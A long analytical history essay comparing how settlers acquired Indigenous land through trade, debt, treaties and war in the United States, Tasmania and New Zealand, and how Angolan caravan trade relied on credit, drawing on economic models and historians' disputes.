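The trading houses would sell at cost. Private traders, who had to make a profit, could not match those prices and would leave the business, so the government would be rid of them without offending anyone. It would also be glad to see influential Native leaders buy on credit. When their debts grew too large to repay, Jefferson wrote, "they become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands". Game was growing scarce, and he wanted Native families to turn to farming and weaving. Once they had small farms, they would have less use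 for their forests and would sell them to buy supplies.

Jefferson told Harrison to cultivate the Indians' affection and protect them from settlers. He hoped the Indians would become citizens, and seems to have believed that the plan was good for them. But he assumed they could see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them". If any tribe was foolish enough to fight, he wrote, the United States should seize its whole country and drive it across the Mississippi, as an example to the rest. Harrison was to keep the letter secret, especially from the Indians.

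The letter was also urgent. Spain had agreed to return Louisiana to France, and Jefferson expected French troops in New Orleans at any moment. He thought Native nations that hoped for French protection would stop selling land, so he wanted Harrison to buy what he could at once. Two months later, France sold Louisiana to the United States, and those nations lost a possible ally before any French troops arrived.

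Debts did lead to land cessions, though not quite as Jefferson had described. The Choctaw of Mississippi owed a large sum to a British firm in Spanish Florida, one of the private traders that the trading houses were supposed to replace. In an 1805 treaty they gave up about four million acres. The United States paid $50,500 and set aside $48,000 of it, mainly to pay their creditors. Congress closed the trading houses in 1822, but merchants kept collecting debts from treaty money for decades. They collected much of what the Santee Sioux received in the 1850s.

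The Hudson's Bay Company also sold on credit, but it needed its hunters to be able to hunt the following year. The United States would accept land as payment, so it could benefit from a debtor's ruin. The same kind of loan could therefore support trade or dispossess the borrower, depending on what the lender wanted.

### Removal

The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million by 1870. Many settlers could not afford land at the government's auctions and occupied it without buying it. An 1807 law allowed the army to evict them, but the army seldom did, and Congress became more sympathetic to squatters as they gained votes. From 1830, a series of laws gave squatters the first right to buy the land they had occupied.

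In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which President Andrew Jackson had made a priority. It let him offer nations in the eastern states land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own, and for the first time it provided money to move them. The House passed it by 102 votes to 97.

The Cherokee had done much of what Jefferson wanted: they farmed, and they had a written constitution and a newspaper. But part of their land lay in Georgia, and it was good for crops and was found to contain gold. When Georgia extended its laws over them, they sued in the Supreme Court. In 1831 the Court called them a "domestic dependent nation", which meant they could not sue Georgia in that court as a foreign state could. In 1832 it ruled in a related case that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Jackson made no effort to enforce the ruling, and Georgia began giving the land to its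 white citizens by lottery that year.

In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without authority from their government, signed the Treaty of New Echota, which exchanged all the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. Most Cherokee protested, but the Senate ratified the treaty with one vote to spare. In 1838 the army rounded up those who had stayed, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died in the camps, on the journey or soon afterwards.

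The outcome was different in Michigan. The federal government was no weaker there than in Georgia, but the climate and soil attracted fewer farmers, so far fewer voters wanted the land. In the late 1830s officials pressed Michigan's Native communities to go west, but they refused, and only 651 of roughly 8,000 people left. Others saved their annuity payments and bought back land at public sales.

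### The raid-or-trade model

In a 1994 article, *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney asked why Americans often bought Native land in the early years but often fought for it later. *Raid or Trade?* uses the same logic as the bargaining model of war, but also accounts for the costs of making a deal and who pays for the fighting.

Each side begins by estimating how it would do in a war. Suppose a tract is worth 100 to whoever holds it. The settlers think they have a 0.7 chance of winning and would lose 20 by fighting, so war is worth 50 to them. The nation living there estimates its chance at 0.5 and would also lose 20, so war is worth 30 to it. Each side would lose 5 by negotiating. The settlers will therefore pay up to 45 for the tract, which leaves them with 50, and the nation will accept 35 or more, so they can agree on a price between 35 and 45.

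As in Fearon's account of war, overconfidence can prevent a land sale, but a change in strength that both sides recognise only lowers the price. If both sides agree that the settlers would win a war nine times out of ten, the Native nation would rather give up the land for nothing than fight. Growing American power should therefore have led to cheaper treaties rather than more wars.

So the model cannot explain the wars without another factor, possibly a higher cost of negotiating. If this cost rises from 5 to 12 for each side, the settlers will pay at most 38 and the nation will accept no less than 42, so they cannot agree on a price. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that eastern nations were mostly farmers whose boundaries their neighbours recognised, whereas Plains nations followed the bison and had trouble enforcing their claims. Settlers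 therefore found it harder to know whom to pay for land on the Plains.

The other possible explanation is a standing army. Suppose the army takes over 15 of the settlers' 20 in war costs. War is then worth 65 to them, so they will pay only 30 for the land, and the sale falls through. Taxpayers and soldiers now bear the 15, so for the United States as a whole, buying at 40 would still have been better than fighting.

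*Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso 2020) develops this last step by comparing the people who gain from a war with the whole population that pays for it. For example, if 1,000 settlers each gain $300 from a war that costs a million taxpayers $1 each, the country loses $700,000. But each settler still comes out $299 ahead and so has a reason to lobby for the war, while a taxpayer who gains nothing from it would save only $1 by stopping it, too little to be worth the effort. When the people who gain from a war also pay for all of it, they can't shift the cost to others.

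Anderson and McChesney add that a permanent army creates professional soldiers who benefit from fighting. Officers needed battles for promotion, and after 1865 their commanders needed a reason to keep a large force.

### What the counts can show

Anderson and McChesney counted treaties and battles by decade. In each decade from 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties, and after the Civil War, battles rose sharply while treaty-making ended. A summary by the International Center for Law & Economics puts the turning point closer to 1830.

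These totals fit the model but are a crude measure. The defeat of 1791 and a skirmish between two patrols each count as one battle. The treaty count also leaves out how freely the signatories agreed.

Accounts of the argument disagree on when the standing army appeared. Reason dates it to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* puts the change from militia to army in 1865. The federal government's first Indian wars began before either date. The army's official list of *Named Campaigns* includes wars against the Miami from 1790, the Creek from 1813 and the Seminole from 1817. Windisch finds that the defeat of 1791 persuaded many Americans that they needed a standing army. Access Genealogy gives a total of 41,122 soldiers for the war in Florida that began in 1835, so taxpayers were already paying for settlers' wars on a large scale.

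The army also shrank for about a decade after 1867, during some of the heaviest fighting on the Plains, though it remained larger than before the Civil War. Too much else changed in those years for the counts to isolate the army's effect. In 1862 Congress granted land along the route of the transcontinental railway, much of which still belonged to Native nations, and promised to end their title as quickly as possible. The bison were disappearing. The Lakota and Comanche were also stronger than most eastern nations had been by the 1820s, and had more reason to think they could win.

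Settlers who had to do their own fighting as part-time soldiers could still choose to massacre people who were unable to fight back. In November 1864 about 700 Colorado volunteers attacked a Cheyenne and Arapaho camp at Sand Creek whose residents believed they were under government protection. The volunteers killed well over a hundred people, mostly women and children. In the 1850s and 1860s authorities in California, Minnesota and Arizona also paid bounties for Native scalps.

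The idea that others paid for the settlers' wars is better supported than the dates given for it. Jefferson had already made the point in 1792, when the army was tiny. A larger army made it easier to shift from buying land to taking it, but settlers also needed a Congress willing to send the army.

### The Acadians and the Mi'kmaq

Candela and Geloso test the argument on the Acadians, French colonists who had no army to support them. They farmed around the Bay of Fundy, in what are now Nova Scotia and New Brunswick. For more than a century before 1755, the Acadians lived beside the Mi'kmaq without violence between the two groups, while French and British colonists elsewhere repeatedly fought their Native neighbours.

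The region changed hands between France and Britain several times, and neither empire governed it closely. The Acadians paid no taxes under France and only a token tax under Britain, which officials occasionally tried to collect. They settled common business in parish assemblies, and the Mi'kmaq did so in councils of leaders called sagamores. These assemblies and councils relied on consensus and could not force anyone to fight. An Acadian who wanted a Mi'kmaw field would have had to fight for it himself or persuade neighbours to help, though they would gain nothing. Candela and Geloso estimate that the Acadians were markedly richer than the colonists of Quebec.

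Quebec, unlike Acadia, had military help from the French Crown. In 1665, when the colony had only 3,215 people, the Crown sent it a regiment of 1,200 men, who marched against the Mohawk. Taxpayers across the French empire shared the cost of this help to the colonists. Without such help, frontier war was expensive. A musket in eighteenth-century Quebec cost 10 to 30 livres, when income per person was about 93 to 136 livres a year, and Native fighters had muskets too.

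The comparison is useful because the Mi'kmaq were not simply peaceful; they fought the British several times in the same period. But the Acadians differed from other colonists in more than their lack of an army. They were few, many had Mi'kmaw relatives, and they farmed mainly on salt marsh they drained with dikes, which took little land the Mi'kmaq used. Any of these differences could have kept the peace regardless of the price of muskets.

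A comparison in one of Candela and Geloso's footnotes complicates their argument. From 1776 to 1867, Canada had fewer and milder conflicts than the United States, even though British taxpayers would have paid for them. But Britain also decided whether to fight, and it needed Native allies and did not want to pay for a war that would benefit only the colonists. After Canada gained control of its policy in 1867, relations with Native peoples deteriorated quickly. Outside money is thus most dangerous when the people who benefit from a war can also start it.

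The Acadian peace ended because of the empires. In 1755 the British army and navy deported most of the Acadians, who had no army with which to attack their neighbours or defend themselves.

### Treaties under threat

Counting treaties as trade assumes that the sellers could have refused. To study how treaty terms changed, Arthur Spirling collected nearly 600 documents from 1784 to 1911 for *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (2012), including agreements that Congress never ratified and those that replaced formal treaties after 1871. He used a computer to measure how similar their texts were and placed them on a scale from mild to harsh based on the results. He used documents whose character historians already knew to determine which end of the scale was harsh.

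Historians had pointed to 1871 as a turning point because the president lost the power to make treaties with Native nations that year and the House of Representatives gained a say. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), Spirling found little change in treaty terms that year. The terms had turned harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the nations weaker. He concludes that when the gap in power is overwhelming, institutional details make little difference to the weaker side.

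In the 1820s treaties still far outnumbered battles, so by that measure the period was peaceful, but the bargaining position of Native sellers collapsed in the same years. The bargaining logic in the raid-or-trade model predicts this combination when both sides know who would win a fight, though it is a mistake to call the result trade.

*The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992), a thesis that Anderson supervised, concluded that the government used its military superiority to reduce what it paid for Native land. Force therefore affected the price even when there was no fighting.

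In *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021) compared when each present-day county first passed from Native to federal control with the density of settlers nearby. Even a thin settler population in the next county made a cession more likely, regardless of the density in the county itself. If Native nations had held secure property rights, the rush of settlers who wanted their land would normally have raised its price. Instead, they sold sooner and, on Spirling's evidence, on worse terms.

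Carlos and her co-authors therefore place the treaties on a range from free exchange to outright theft, with no sharp line between the two. Officials also came back to renegotiate, and in some places they took land in as many as five separate transactions. Carlos and her co-authors also object to the idea that vague Native land rights caused the trouble. The nations had many different property systems, but each knew its own territory, and it was often Americans who ignored the boundary.

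Chelsea Pardini and Ana Espinola-Arredondo turn this criticism into a model in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*. In the model, settlers can use violence, including threats and the destruction of game animals, before making an offer. The Native nation then resists, the settlers name a price, and the nation either accepts it or fights for the land. The lowest price the nation will accept is *B*/(*γλ*), where *B* is what the land is worth to the nation, *γ* is how much it values settlers' money, and *λ* is the level of earlier violence, starting at 1.

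Suppose the land is worth 100 to the nation, which values a dollar at half its face value because it has little use for settlers' goods. Without coercion, it will not sell for less than $200. If the settlers raise *λ* to 4, the nation's chance of keeping the land in a war falls to one in four in the model. Refusing is then worth only 25 to the nation, so it will sell for $50. If it has also come to depend on settlers' goods and values a dollar at 0.8, it will sell for about $31. Jefferson meant his trading houses to increase this dependence.

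The settlers buy the land with or without violence, provided it is worth at least 200 to them. Violence lowers the price by three quarters, but both cases produce one treaty and no battle, so counting treaties and battles would not reveal the difference.

The model assumes that earlier violence improves the settlers' odds, so it cannot be used as evidence of that effect. It also treats all settlers, soldiers and officials as one player with a shared budget, which leaves out their disputes over who pays. But it is closer than the raid-or-trade model to what Jefferson described, since he planned to use purchase and intimidation together.

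### Who gained from removal

Georgia's citizens profited greatly from Cherokee removal because they received the land in a lottery for a small fee, while the federal government paid for the treaty and the soldiers. The federal government had little of the land to sell because it had promised in 1802 to clear Native title in Georgia in exchange for the state's claims further west. Most of the opposition to the Removal Act came from the North, partly on moral and religious grounds. Northern taxpayers would also have to help pay for removal without receiving any of the land.

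Florida was a much worse bargain. The United States had bought Spain's claim to it for $5 million, but the war of 1835–1842 to remove the Seminole cost $30–40 million by the usual estimates. About 1,500 soldiers died, most of them from disease. The army sent about 4,000 people west and left several hundred in the swamps. Few settlers wanted that land, though slaveholders wanted to close a refuge for people escaping slavery.

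The treasury did better in Alabama and Mississippi, where it sold former Choctaw and Creek land to cotton planters and speculators during a national land boom. Federal land sales across the country reached nearly $25 million in 1836. Much of the money from this land might have come in anyway, because buyers who could not get land in Mississippi could have bought it in Illinois.

Removal probably cost ordinary taxpayers far more than it was worth to them, even if land sales covered much of the spending. It made sense for planters, speculators and the politicians they voted for. Jackson also argued that independent nations inside the states were a military danger, but that argument was weak by 1830. Britain had given up its alliances on the Great Lakes, Spain had left Florida, and the Cherokee had fought on Jackson's side in 1814.

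Federal leaders could still respond to costs they had to bear themselves. In 1864 the army marched about 8,000 Navajo some 300 miles to a camp in New Mexico, where perhaps a quarter of those held died. In 1868 the government let the survivors go home. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo attribute this decision to the expense of feeding and guarding them rather than to the death toll. The Navajo homeland was dry, and few Americans wanted it at the time.

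### Broken treaties and later wars

A government that breaks its agreements should find it harder to make new ones, and so have to fight more often. Some of the history supports this, as when broken boundary agreements drove the nations of the Ohio Country into the alliance that destroyed an American army in 1791.

In Minnesota the government did not deliver payments it owed the Santee Sioux for their 24 million acres. The crops failed, and in August 1862 the Santee went to war. In about a month of fighting they killed hundreds of settlers. The army then hanged 38 men in the largest mass execution in American history. To calm Minnesotans who wanted more hangings, President Lincoln promised the state $2 million, more than the price of the land, according to *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*.

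In 1868, after Lakota fighters and their allies had forced the army to abandon its forts in Lakota hunting grounds, the United States guaranteed the Lakota a large reservation that included the Black Hills. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and the Lakota refused to sell the hills. In the war that followed, the Lakota and the Cheyenne killed more than 260 men under George Custer in June 1876. Congress took the hills in 1877.

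California is the main counterexample. In 1851 and 1852 more than a hundred Native groups signed 18 treaties, giving up most of the state and keeping about 8.5 million acres. The Senate rejected all 18 and kept them secret, and the nations lost their land without payment. John Weller, a senator from California, explained that miners would invade the reservations whatever the treaties promised, and that "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders". The state's Native population was already falling catastrophically from disease, hunger and killing, and the groups that had signed could not punish the United States for breaking its promises.

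Weller's excuse also describes a commitment problem that the simple models leave out. American negotiators may have meant what they promised, but they could not bind the miners or the voters who elected the Senate. By then, a Native leader had to judge the good faith of both the negotiator and thousands of strangers who had not yet arrived.

Broken treaties therefore made later wars costlier where nations could still fight, but did little to restrain the government once they no longer could. Congress had agreed in 1871 to honour about 368 treaties already in force, as American Indian's *1871* notes, but in 1889 it broke up what was left of the great Lakota reservation. Its commissioners got the signatures they needed through pressure and promises about rations, which Congress then cut. In December 1890, at Wounded Knee in South Dakota, soldiers killed at least 150 Lakota, many of them women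 and children, while disarming them.

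## Tasmania and New Zealand, 1803–1872

In 1803 Britain founded a colony in Tasmania, the island south of mainland Australia that it then called Van Diemen's Land. It never signed a treaty with the Indigenous people there, but in New Zealand it signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs in 1840. Settlers in both places wanted land for sheep and crops, and they took much of it by war. Within about thirty years of the colony's founding, hardly any Aboriginal people still lived freely in Tasmania. Māori, who were far more numerous and had guns, lost their land over a much longer period and never lost all of it.

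### Sealers in Bass Strait

In 1797 Europeans found huge seal colonies in Bass Strait, between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. By 1810 hunters had killed so many seals that most of the big gangs left, but crews of three to five men stayed. Clements (2013), in *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land*, describes how some of them traded with Aboriginal bands of thirty to eighty people on Tasmania's north coast. The sealers offered seal carcasses and European goods in exchange for women, or for help in seizing women from other bands.

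This trade went on until at least 1816, but by then sealers were already raiding. They looked for campfires, shot the men and carried off women and girls. At first they mainly wanted sex. Then one crew came back from a trip, found that the women had caught a supply of kangaroo, and decided to make them hunt from then on. The women also dived for shellfish, crewed boats and taught the sealers to harvest mutton-birds, which kept the men in business after the seals were gone. Sealers sold women to each other, in one case for four seal skins, worth about £3, when a good hunting dog cost £5. Two historians have identified fifty sealers who together held at least 124 women.

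In their histories of the strait, Patsy Cameron and Lyndall Ryan present many of these women as willing wives. Clements thinks the evidence of abduction, including testimony from the women themselves, is too strong for that view.

The sealers came to depend on the women for their living, but the women had little leverage because they could not leave. The sea kept them on the islands and kept their relatives from taking revenge.

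### Sheep and the Black War

For the first decade or so there was little fighting in Tasmania's interior because few colonists went there. As late as 1815 the colony had fewer than 2,000 people. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain sent more convicts and granted land to free settlers, who put sheep on the open grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted kangaroo. By 1824 there were 12,313 colonists. Sheep farming needed a lot of land but few workers, and convicts did most of the work, so settlers had almost nothing to lose if their dealings with Aboriginal bands broke down.

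Nobody knows how many Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania in 1803. Clements accepts an estimate of about 3,500, Ryan prefers about 7,000, and Keith Windschuttle, who disputes most of what other historians have written about the war, puts it below 2,000. By 1824 perhaps 1,000 were left in the eastern half. Venereal disease had lowered the birth rate, and there may have been epidemics that no colonist recorded.

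Colonial Tasmania had six men for every woman, and some frontiersmen took Aboriginal women and children by force. The Conversation's *Tasmania's Black War* identifies these abductions as the main immediate trigger of the war of 1824–1831, and the invasion of Aboriginal land as its underlying cause. Aboriginal attacks rose from 20 in 1824 to 259 in 1830. The attackers, who had only spears and clubs, raided huts by day. They learned that a musket took about thirty seconds to reload, so they would provoke a man into firing and then rush him. Colonists attacked Aboriginal camps at night.

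The war killed 223 colonists and wounded 226. The Aboriginal toll is much less certain, with evidence for 306 individual killings. The Conversation's *Noted works* reports a later estimate by Clements that colonists killed more than 600 of the 1,000 people in the war zone. Windschuttle has claimed that two colonists died for every Aboriginal person, while Ryan puts the ratio at four Aboriginal deaths for every colonist.

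In 1830 the governor, George Arthur, sent 550 soldiers and 1,650 settlers and convicts, about a tenth of the colony's population, across the settled districts in a line to drive the Aboriginal bands onto a peninsula, but they caught almost nobody. A year later most colonists still believed they faced at least 500 people in the east, when there were probably fewer than 100. The last band to surrender there, on 31 December 1831, had sixteen men, nine women and one child.

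### Whether a treaty was possible in Tasmania

In 1832 Arthur wrote that it had been "a fatal error" not to make a treaty when the colony began. Reynolds (2011), in *An Indelible Stain?*, suggests that Arthur may have felt real regret, been appealing to humanitarian superiors in London, or both. Windschuttle thinks there was nobody to make a treaty with. According to the University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014), he argued that Aboriginal Tasmanians had no concept of owning land and were politically incapable of making an agreement.

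The bands' conduct is hard to reconcile with this, because they had made deals with sealers and the last of them negotiated their own surrender. Arthur would have needed separate agreements with many bands, some of them enemies of one another. But American and Canadian officials faced the same difficulty and still signed treaties.

Arthur did not consider negotiating until the war was well under way. So That We Remember's *December 1*, which reproduces Ryan's account, describes two proposals from 1828. Jorgen Jorgenson, a convict who had explored the central plateau, wanted to reserve 8,500 hectares of its best hunting ground for the people who lived there. Arthur preferred a reserve in the far north-east, although he knew that settling Aboriginal people outside their own country went against their beliefs. In April he divided the island by proclamation. He hoped to open talks with "certain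 chiefs" but warned that he would expel by force anyone who resisted.

By 1831 it was probably too late for a negotiated peace. The chief justice, John Pedder, proposed sending British representatives to live with the bands, but Clements dismisses the idea as untenable at that stage. Arthur had little control over convicts and stockmen on the frontier, so a band that trusted his word would still have had to fear their attacks. American negotiators had the same commitment problem with settlers.

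George Augustus Robinson, a builder from Hobart, reached a kind of agreement with the Aboriginal people. Between 1830 and 1834 he travelled with Aboriginal envoys and persuaded most of those who remained to give themselves up. He promised them food, houses and respect for their customs, and told them they could stay in their own country or return to it. Reynolds has argued that this amounted to a verbal treaty. Higgins (2006), a doctoral thesis, examines how far Arthur himself took part in making a treaty and does not challenge Reynolds's claim. It is unclear how much the government knew of Robinson's promises, but it had already decided on exile.

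About 200 people went to Flinders Island in Bass Strait, where influenza, pneumonia and tuberculosis had killed well over half of them by 1839. In 1846 the survivors petitioned Queen Victoria about their agreement with Robinson and Arthur. They wrote, as quoted by the advocacy group ANTAR, "We have made our part of it good".

On this evidence, negotiation was possible in the early years, when the colony was weak, but nobody in authority tried it. An early treaty might not have lasted once thousands of settlers arrived, but it would have given the bands something to appeal to.

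Aboriginal Tasmanian communities exist today, although people who cite Tasmania in arguments about AI often say that Aboriginal Tasmanians died out. Many of these communities descend from women whom sealers took to offshore islands. The state government commissioned the Tasmanian Department of Premier and Cabinet's *Pathway to Truth-Telling and Treaty* (2021) partly to hear what the communities wanted. Some archaeologists have argued that Aboriginal Tasmanians lost skills such as fishing and making bone tools during thousands of years of isolation. Others dispute this and see the changes as sensible adaptations to the island.

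### Muskets, wheat and the Treaty of Waitangi

Māori had been selling to Europeans for decades before Britain claimed New Zealand. They supplied ships with food and exported timber and flax. In 1828 a trader named John Kent married a daughter of the Waikato chief Te Wherowhero and began shipping the tribe's flax, pork and potatoes to Australia, according to *Pre-market economy*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's national encyclopedia.

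Many Māori tribes spent the proceeds of trade on muskets. Keane, in *Te Māori i te ohanga*, describes an arms race in the 1820s and 1830s in which some tribes worked so hard to produce goods for sale that they could not grow enough food for themselves. Wars between the tribes killed thousands of people and left Māori with guns and long practice in building fortifications against gunfire, neither of which the Tasmanians had.

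In 1840 New Zealand had about 2,000 Europeans and perhaps 80,000 Māori. Britain wanted to govern its own subjects there and to forestall both France and private land buyers. It had far too few troops to conquer the country, so its officials asked the chiefs for consent. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the chiefs ceded sovereignty, kept their lands for as long as they wished and agreed to sell only to the Crown. In the Māori text, which most of them signed, they granted the Crown a right to govern and kept their own chiefly authority, and the two sides later fought over the difference.

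For about fifteen years the colony needed Māori farmers. Many early settlements relied on them for food, and after the Australian gold rushes began in 1851, Māori also shipped large amounts of wheat across the Tasman Sea to feed the miners. According to New Zealand Wars' *Māori Economic Decline*, the Te Ātiawa people at Waitara, in the Taranaki district, owned 35 ploughs, 40 carts, 300 cattle and 150 horses in the 1850s. *For a season quite the rage?* (2004) argues that most of the flour mills and ships Māori bought were well-considered investments, though later writers often dismissed them as status symbols.

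Early in 1856 the price of wheat collapsed because Australian farmers had brought in a large harvest. Māori growers held back their produce, hoping for a better price. The government's Māori-language newspaper advised them to sell, since buyers could get all the grain they wanted from Australia and California (reprinted in Meeting Place's *Pioneering Exporters*, 2014). Exports recovered the next year but had stopped by 1860. Māori farmers were as productive as before, but their customers had found other suppliers.

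Meanwhile the settlers were turning to sheep and wanted more land. By 1858 there were about 59,000 settlers and about 56,000 Māori. According to an article in the collection of the National Library of New Zealand, settlers pressed Māori hardest to sell at the height of the boom, when prosperity was drawing in newcomers. The slump alone therefore does not explain the pressure, since the boom that made Māori farmers valuable as suppliers also brought in people who wanted their farms.

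### The invasion of the Waikato

In 1858 a group of chiefs placed their lands under the authority of a Māori king, so that nobody could sell the land piecemeal. They chose Te Wherowhero, the trader's father-in-law, who took the name Pōtatau. Europeans could still live in the king's territory if they accepted his law. Many settlers thought this arrangement was incompatible with British rule, and it also closed some of the best farmland near Auckland to them.

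Fighting broke out in Taranaki in 1860 over the government's purchase of land at Waitara, which the senior chief there had refused to sell. Some of the king's followers joined in, and settlers began to call for a decisive war against the Waikato tribes.

The government planned to take Māori land before it had a rebellion to punish. According to Te Ara, the premier, Alfred Domett, proposed to Governor George Grey on 5 May 1863 that they confiscate the land of Māori "in a state of rebellion". On 9 July Grey ordered Māori living between Auckland and the king's territory to swear allegiance to the Queen. Three days later British troops crossed into the king's territory. By August, according to The Spinoff's *Remembering raupatu* (2021), the government was recruiting soldiers by promising them a share of the land they were about to seize.

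About 14,000 British and colonial troops took part in the campaign, against some 4,000 Māori. It lasted until April 1864. The Waikato people then withdrew south to the territory of their allies, the Ngāti Maniapoto, and the army did not follow them.

The Crown confiscated 1,202,172 acres in the Waikato under an Act of December 1863. NZHistory's *Legacy of war* records that the Crown kept 887,808 acres and returned 314,364 to people it judged not to have rebelled, some of whom may not have been the right owners. The Crown also took 1,244,300 acres in Taranaki. New Zealand Wars' *Land Confiscations* puts the national total at 3,490,737 acres, about a twentieth of New Zealand, though this seems to include land the Crown later gave back. Tribes that had fought for the government also lost land.

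Māori lost more land through sales than through confiscation. The Crown had bought nearly all of the thinly populated South Island by the 1860s. From 1865 a Native Land Court converted land that tribes held in common into titles that individuals could sell. Many Māori tried to boycott the court.

Military strength did win Māori some gains. The king's followers governed their own territory south of the confiscation line until 1881, and King Tāwhiao, Pōtatau's son, turned down repeated offers of reserves on the land the Crown had taken. In 1867 Parliament created four Māori seats. The treaty also mattered, though much later. A royal commission set up in 1926 found the Waikato confiscation excessive, and in 1995 the Crown apologised and transferred cash and land worth NZ$170 million, or about NZ$190 for each acre it had kept.

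### Land, numbers and time

By the 1820s Tasmanian settlers gained nothing from trade with Aboriginal people, while Māori trade was valuable to New Zealand's settlers until a few years before the Waikato war. The loss of the Māori export trade removed one reason for restraint, but the land settlers could seize does more to explain the wars in both colonies. They wanted to graze sheep or grow crops on it themselves and, unlike fur traders, did not need the people who lived there.

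Growing settler numbers increased the demand for land and made it easier to take. According to *Tasmania's Black War*, a hundred new colonists replaced every one the Tasmanians killed. The Tasmanian bands had no comparable reserves. Their attacks could ruin a family or empty a district for a season, but could not reduce the colony's population.

This matters more than any difference in fighting ability. So That We Remember's *December 14* compares the Black War with the war that the Māori leader Te Kooti fought from 1868 to 1872, which killed 212 colonists and allied Māori and 399 of the government's opponents. The Tasmanians, who had no guns, killed slightly more than 212 colonists, but Clements estimates that they lost 60 per cent of their people in the war zone. About 2,150 of the government's Māori opponents died in all the New Zealand wars from 1845 to 1872, less than 4 per cent of the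 Māori population of 1858.

Outsiders restrained neither colony for long. Humanitarians in London made Arthur more cautious and helped bring about the Treaty of Waitangi, but in 1863 Britain supplied most of the troops who invaded the Waikato. Stockmen and sealers began much of the violence in Tasmania, and many stockmen died in it, whereas a governor and his ministers planned the war in New Zealand. British taxpayers paid for much of that war, as American taxpayers had paid for frontier settlers' wars.

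Comparing the two cases cannot show how much of the better outcome in New Zealand was due to the treaty and how much to the strength of the people who signed it. Britain negotiated where it faced tens of thousands of armed people. ANTAR's *Treaty in Tasmania* (2022) notes that Arthur recommended a treaty for the new colony of South Australia. Britain founded that colony in 1836 without one.

Māori strength did not delay a major war by much either. The Black War began 21 years after the first colonists landed in Tasmania, and the invasion of the Waikato came 23 years after the Treaty of Waitangi. The outcomes differed more. Settlers held the whole east of Tasmania by 1832, while Māori still owned roughly two fifths of the North Island in 1890, 50 years after the treaty. The Māori population began to recover soon afterwards, and the king's people were still organised enough in 1995 to negotiate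 for what their great-grandparents had lost.

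## Trade, informal control and annexation in Africa and Siam, 1807–1909

Settlers took most of Tasmania and New Zealand because they wanted to farm there. Few Europeans wanted to farm in tropical Africa, where fever killed a large share of those who went, and European traders needed Africans to grow or gather the goods they bought. Europeans traded along the West African coast for some four centuries with little conquest. Then, between 1884 and 1898, a few European states divided most of the continent. Siam, now Thailand, traded with some of the same states on terms it had little power to refuse, but none of them ruled it.

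### Trading with people who could rob you

In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans travelled between the Portuguese ports of Angola and the villages around the upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people, though a few had thousands. The traders were African, Portuguese or of mixed descent. They brought cloth, gin, tobacco, beads and guns, and bought ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. The villages could get guns only from the caravans, and most villages had no defences. No government had authority over both sides. In *Trading with Bandits*, Leeson (2007) asked why the caravans did not take the goods by force.

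The threat of losing future business could not restrain a caravan able to come back and steal again. The villagers could not move out of its way and had little hope of catching it once it left for the coast.

In Leeson's model, a caravan's choice depends on how much the villagers keep in store. Suppose a caravan can earn 5 by staying at home. If the village has a large stock of ivory and wax, a visiting caravan earns 8 by buying it and 10 by stealing it, so it steals. If the village keeps only what it needs to live on, theft brings 3 and trade brings 2 after the cost of the journey, so the caravan stays at home and the villagers are safe but give up the trade.

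Credit let them have both, because they could keep their stocks low, take cloth and tobacco in advance, and promise to collect ivory and rubber later. A caravan could not steal rubber that was still in the forest. In the example, the caravan would gain 8 from credit but would have to wait for it. If it values later gains at 0.9 times immediate ones, credit is worth 7.2 to it, more than either theft or staying at home. If it values them at only 0.5 times immediate ones, credit is worth 4, and it would stay at home.

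A trader who had lent goods to a village also needed its people alive and able to work, so he had a reason to stop other caravans from attacking them. Leeson's evidence for this last point is weak, because his example is of chiefs and traders who had three caravans plundered over a business dispute, not of traders defending a village that owed them goods.

Some villages, whose wealth was in cattle and slaves they could not hide, demanded tribute before they would trade. If stealing from such a village is worth 6, the patient caravan still prefers trading on credit, which is worth 7.2, and will pay up to 1.2 for permission to trade. The impatient caravan robs the village anyway. Tribute from peaceful visitors therefore helped cover the losses from violent ones, like an insurance premium. Villagers often asked for things they could consume at once, such as an ox or alcohol, so that the tribute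 would not be stolen too.

The evidence comes from about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. One Portuguese trader called credit "indispensable", and a German traveller described lenders waiting months or years for their goods. The villagers were not always desperate to sell. The explorer Verney Lovett Cameron complained that some already had so much cloth that they would sell him nothing, or asked more than he could afford.

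Slave trading is the biggest problem for this account. Portugal banned the export of slaves from Angola in 1836, but caravans kept buying captives and selling them to other African communities or, illegally, at the coast. Slaves also carried many of the caravans' loads. A village could delay collecting rubber until someone had paid for it, but its people were always there to seize. Leeson accepts that credit gave little protection against slave-seekers. He finds that references to credit are rare before 1850 and common afterwards, when ivory, rubber and wax were replacing slaves. This fits his theory, but his sources mainly cover the later period, so the scarcity of earlier references is weak evidence.

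Low stocks also left lenders with little except people to seize when a debtor did not pay. One trader settled a chief's debt by seizing ten men and ten goats. Credit made peaceful trade possible, but the region remained violent. Cameron described caravans whose men got no wages but were allowed to loot the country for food and slaves.

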